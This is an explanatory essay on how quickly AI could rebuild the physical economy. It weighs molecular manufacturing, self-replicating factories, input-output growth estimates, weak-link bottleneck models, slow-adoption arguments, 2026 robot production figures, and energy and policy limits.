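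## How fast the physical economy could be rebuilt

An AI system with full legal authority would still need steel, electricity and machine tools. Some believers in the Singularity have assumed it would get them almost immediately. In a 1998 comment on Vinge's paper, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote that a self-improving AI might take off in a fraction of a second. He said that any day could bring "the last sunrise before the Earth and Sun are reshaped into computing elements". He has since disowned his writing from that period, but some careful thinkers now defend a milder claim, that AI would rebuild the economy within years.

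There are two proposals for how the physical economy could be rebuilt. One relies on machines the size of molecules, and the other on robots and factories that build more robots and factories.

### Molecular manufacturing

In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines, which he called assemblers, that would follow a program to put individual molecules in place, rather than cutting, melting and moulding material in bulk as ordinary factories do. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler, so their number could grow quickly. If one gram of assemblers doubled every day, and had enough energy and raw material, it would weigh about a million tonnes after 40 days. A forecast of total change within days or weeks depends on something like this, because nobody can build ordinary factories that fast.

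Nobody has built a general assembler. Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, and some bacteria do it in 20 minutes. But cells build from a narrow range of parts and can't make a steel beam. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, warned that even people who could make powerful tiny devices might find it very hard to make useful things with them.

In 1998, Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if either molecular manufacturing or superintelligence arrived without the other. He expected molecular manufacturing alone to bring very fast progress but no Singularity, because people would still have to design all the complicated machines. He thought superintelligence alone might still lead to a Singularity. Important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thoughts and experiences, though the Earth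 would not become a giant computer in a few days.

That last condition makes the claim much easier to satisfy. Data centres could start running millions of new minds while every road, farm and power station stayed as it was. Someone who cares mainly about minds might say the world had been transformed, even though the physical economy had not been rebuilt.

### More's "Surge"

The philosopher Max More answered Vinge the same year. He doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, since the world already had plenty of human-level minds and they had not worked out how to make much smarter ones. He doubted even more that a superintelligence, once it existed, would change everything within hours, days or weeks.

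More argued that a superintelligence could not change the world alone. It would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others", including people, companies and other machines. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up the processes around it by only a fraction, and it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before redesigning their work enough to show clear gains in productivity. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with the old rules lasting for years at least.

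He expected physical change to be slow unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology came before superintelligence. The pace would also depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people, and he expected little effect from one or a few.

Both conditions weaken More's objection today. Developers can run many copies of a model, so a lone superintelligence is unlikely, and robotics is already improving. A company staffed entirely by AI would not have to wait for slower colleagues, but it would still have to wait for suppliers, customers and building inspectors, so the economy could not be rebuilt within a week. If such companies came to dominate, though, slower organisations would no longer limit the speed of change, and his argument gives little reason to expect the change to take a century.

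### Factories that build factories

Forethought, the think tank where Tom Davidson works, has studied how such growth might unfold. Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages:

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | Tenfold output within a few years |
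| Autonomous factories | Robots | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build with molecular precision | Eventually doubling in days or weeks |

The time an economy needs to grow by a given factor is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so an economy that doubles every year takes about 3.3 years to grow tenfold.

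| Doubling time | Tenfold growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| One year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Two years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 78 years | 234 years |

The starting size matters too. If the robot economy begins at a thousandth of the size of the existing one, it needs ten doublings to catch up, which takes ten years at one doubling a year. People could shorten this by building a much larger stock of robots in the first stage.

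Forethought's figures are rough. A critic quoted in the discussion of *The industrial explosion* thinks the estimate for human labour is too low, because the best workers may be many times better than a bell curve implies, so AI guidance could raise everyone else's productivity further. Another reader objects to treating the rate at which living things reproduce as an upper bound for machines, just as a cheetah's speed is not an upper bound for a robot's. Even so, an insect only has to copy itself, while an industrial economy has to copy its mines, power stations and chip factories. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation that covers the case for weekly doubling, also raises natural resources as a possible limit.

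The yearly figure has better support. Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining goes into making aluminium. Binder treats robots and computer chips as replacements for workers, so labour becomes something the economy can manufacture. Binder then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

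The physical economy could double about once a year using American production methods from 2017, with no new science. Even with construction delays, doubling would take well under two years. If half of all output went to people instead of new machines, it would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and because extra factories would have no one to staff them.

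Binder expects a slower start. Even if suitable AI arrived today, overall production would take several years to double, because machine tools and robots are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid one another for equipment and builders.

All of this assumes AI that can do every job those industries need, including the physical ones, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to that. The tables also leave out permits and unwritten know-how. In 1998 Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology on its own. He guessed somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. If he was right, a robot economy would have to start large or trade with everyone else, and trade would make it depend again on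 the slower organisations More described.

### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth mostly start from bottlenecks. In a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, production needs many tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". Their production function is of the same kind as the one for compute and research labour, here with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.3. If machines did a set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

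(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that those tasks account for now and σ is the elasticity.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from infinitely good software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work adds less than a fifth to GDP, because people still have to do the physical work. But this calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. Cognitive work earns about half of all pay, so if those workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the labour in those jobs would double. The same model then gives a gain of nearly a half, which is much larger but still far short of an explosion.

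Computers provide some support for the idea. Jones notes that he has about 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he would have had in the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of US output has stayed at a few per cent since the 1980s.

For longer forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over more tasks each year, including tasks in research. They ran the model with two rates of improvement:

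| Assumption | Growth forecast |
|---|---|
| Machines keep improving as they have across US business | 2.5% a year by 2075, with incomes in 2060 only 13% above the old trend |
| All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry | About 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040, and infinite income around 2060 unless some tasks always need people |

The weak-link model allows an explosion, but only once machines can do nearly everything. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links. Computers can do a calculation very quickly, but people still decide which calculation to do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) states the practical conclusion in its title, while accepting that AI's abilities will keep growing quickly.

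One weakness in the historical half of the study is that Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that across US business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks, but that figure drops to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported. In the slow forecast, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them, so we could learn very little from early growth figures about which future was coming.

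Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation could happen sooner than Jones is willing to assume. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Past automation seems a poor guide to the kind of AI that Binder has in mind. Engineers used to design a separate machine for each task, so the weak links disappeared one at a time. A system that could learn any job would remove many of them at once. Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before the supply of workers ran out. That is right only if those workers can learn the task. If it takes five years to train a high-voltage engineer, even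 millions of former accountants won't add much to production until they finish training.

### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades for a different reason. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate processes, each with its own speed limit. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

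Progress is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradual testing on real roads. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It did well in the software company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

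Even free software spreads more slowly than the number of users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that, at a later point, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using its newer abilities on a given day. Altman reported that those shares rose to 7% and 24% within days of GPT-5's release in August 2025, when the software began choosing the more powerful reasoning mode by itself. Some of the delay therefore came from the product's design rather than people's habits.

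AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Its example is Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was soon back in use by millions. The objection is fair for chatbots but less convincing for power grids and chemical plants, where a reckless owner can lose the facility.

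AI companies are a better example of aggressive adoption. If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the doubling happened within about a year. But Anthropic's engineers build the tools they use and work almost entirely on computers, so a steel company could not simply copy them.

AI Futures Project also expects self-improving AI to become so capable that present limits on it stop mattering. Narayanan once said that self-improvement would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he conceded that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which he said self-improvement could cause. He still thinks no single laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still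 hold that people and organisations will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will.

Daily life in 2026 looks more like their forecast than like an explosion. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life", and Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds its adoption so normal that it is boring. But the productivity figure above dates from 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves, so it doesn't measure what they contribute now. Slow growth today also wouldn't be strong evidence against Binder, who forecasts rapid growth only once AI can run factories without people.

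### Robots in 2026

According to Binder, today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes by themselves, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Factories also need reliability, which is harder to achieve. A robot that could pick up and pack a part with 96% success would be useful if a person could fix the failures, but it would complete 20 such steps in a row without a failure only 44% of the time.

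General-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, which gives some support to Binder's argument that an AI able to do any remote job could also operate a robot. But so far they mostly supply the high-level commands. The fine movements come from systems trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control.

The number of robots is a more obvious limit. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give these estimates:

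| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The doubling time for humanoid robots is shorter than Forethought's, but their numbers are growing from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The more mature market for robotic arms has grown much more slowly.

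Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. A new factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant could take less than a year. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current world production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to them.

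They think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. A robot that worked around the clock at human speed would work about as many hours as four people, so ten million robots would add the equivalent of only about 1% of the world's 3.6 billion workers. But if factories made 10 million in 2031 and doubled production every year, the robots could match the whole workforce in 2037.

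That last step assumes that no robot wears out and that parts suppliers keep up. On the other hand, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Their estimates therefore apply best to the early years. Based on them, rebuilding the economy this way looks impossible within days but possible within a decade or so if the AI is good enough.

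### Delay and prevention

Many of the objections to rapid growth are reasons for delay, and would not stop it for good.

| Obstacle | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Building factories and making scarce parts | Delays each expansion by months or years |
| Reorganising workplaces and training people | Delays adoption, perhaps by decades in existing firms |
| Running out of cheap oil, or choosing not to burn fossil fuels | Slows doubling to nearer two years than one |
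| Tasks that machines cannot do yet | Slow growth until machines learn them |
| Essential tasks that machines can never do | End the explosion, though incomes may be far higher by then |
| A worldwide ban that everyone obeys | Prevents the explosion while it lasts |

Electrification took decades, but it did happen, and new firms may be able to design plants around robots from the start instead of rearranging old factories. Delay still matters a great deal because it gives governments time to respond and can decide a contest between countries. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production.

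If some essential tasks always needed people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. Binder replies that babysitters and singers are irrelevant to how fast robots can build mines and factories. Both can be right, because Binder counts physical output, while Jones and Tonetti count the value of everything people buy. For example, a country could produce a hundred times as much steel while the price of care from a human nurse kept rising.

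Physics also limits growth. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs sunlight at about 120,000 trillion watts. If energy use doubled along with output, it would match all that sunlight after about 13 doublings. Output on Earth could therefore double every week for only about three months, or every year for about 13 years. By then, the economy would be thousands of times larger than today's, so this limit still leaves room for enough growth to transform the world.

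People could also decide not to build such an economy. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours, and some country would be tempted. But only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and those countries could delay everyone else for years, until others learned to make the chips. Moonshot's trouble getting compute shows that one government's rules can hold back a company on another continent.
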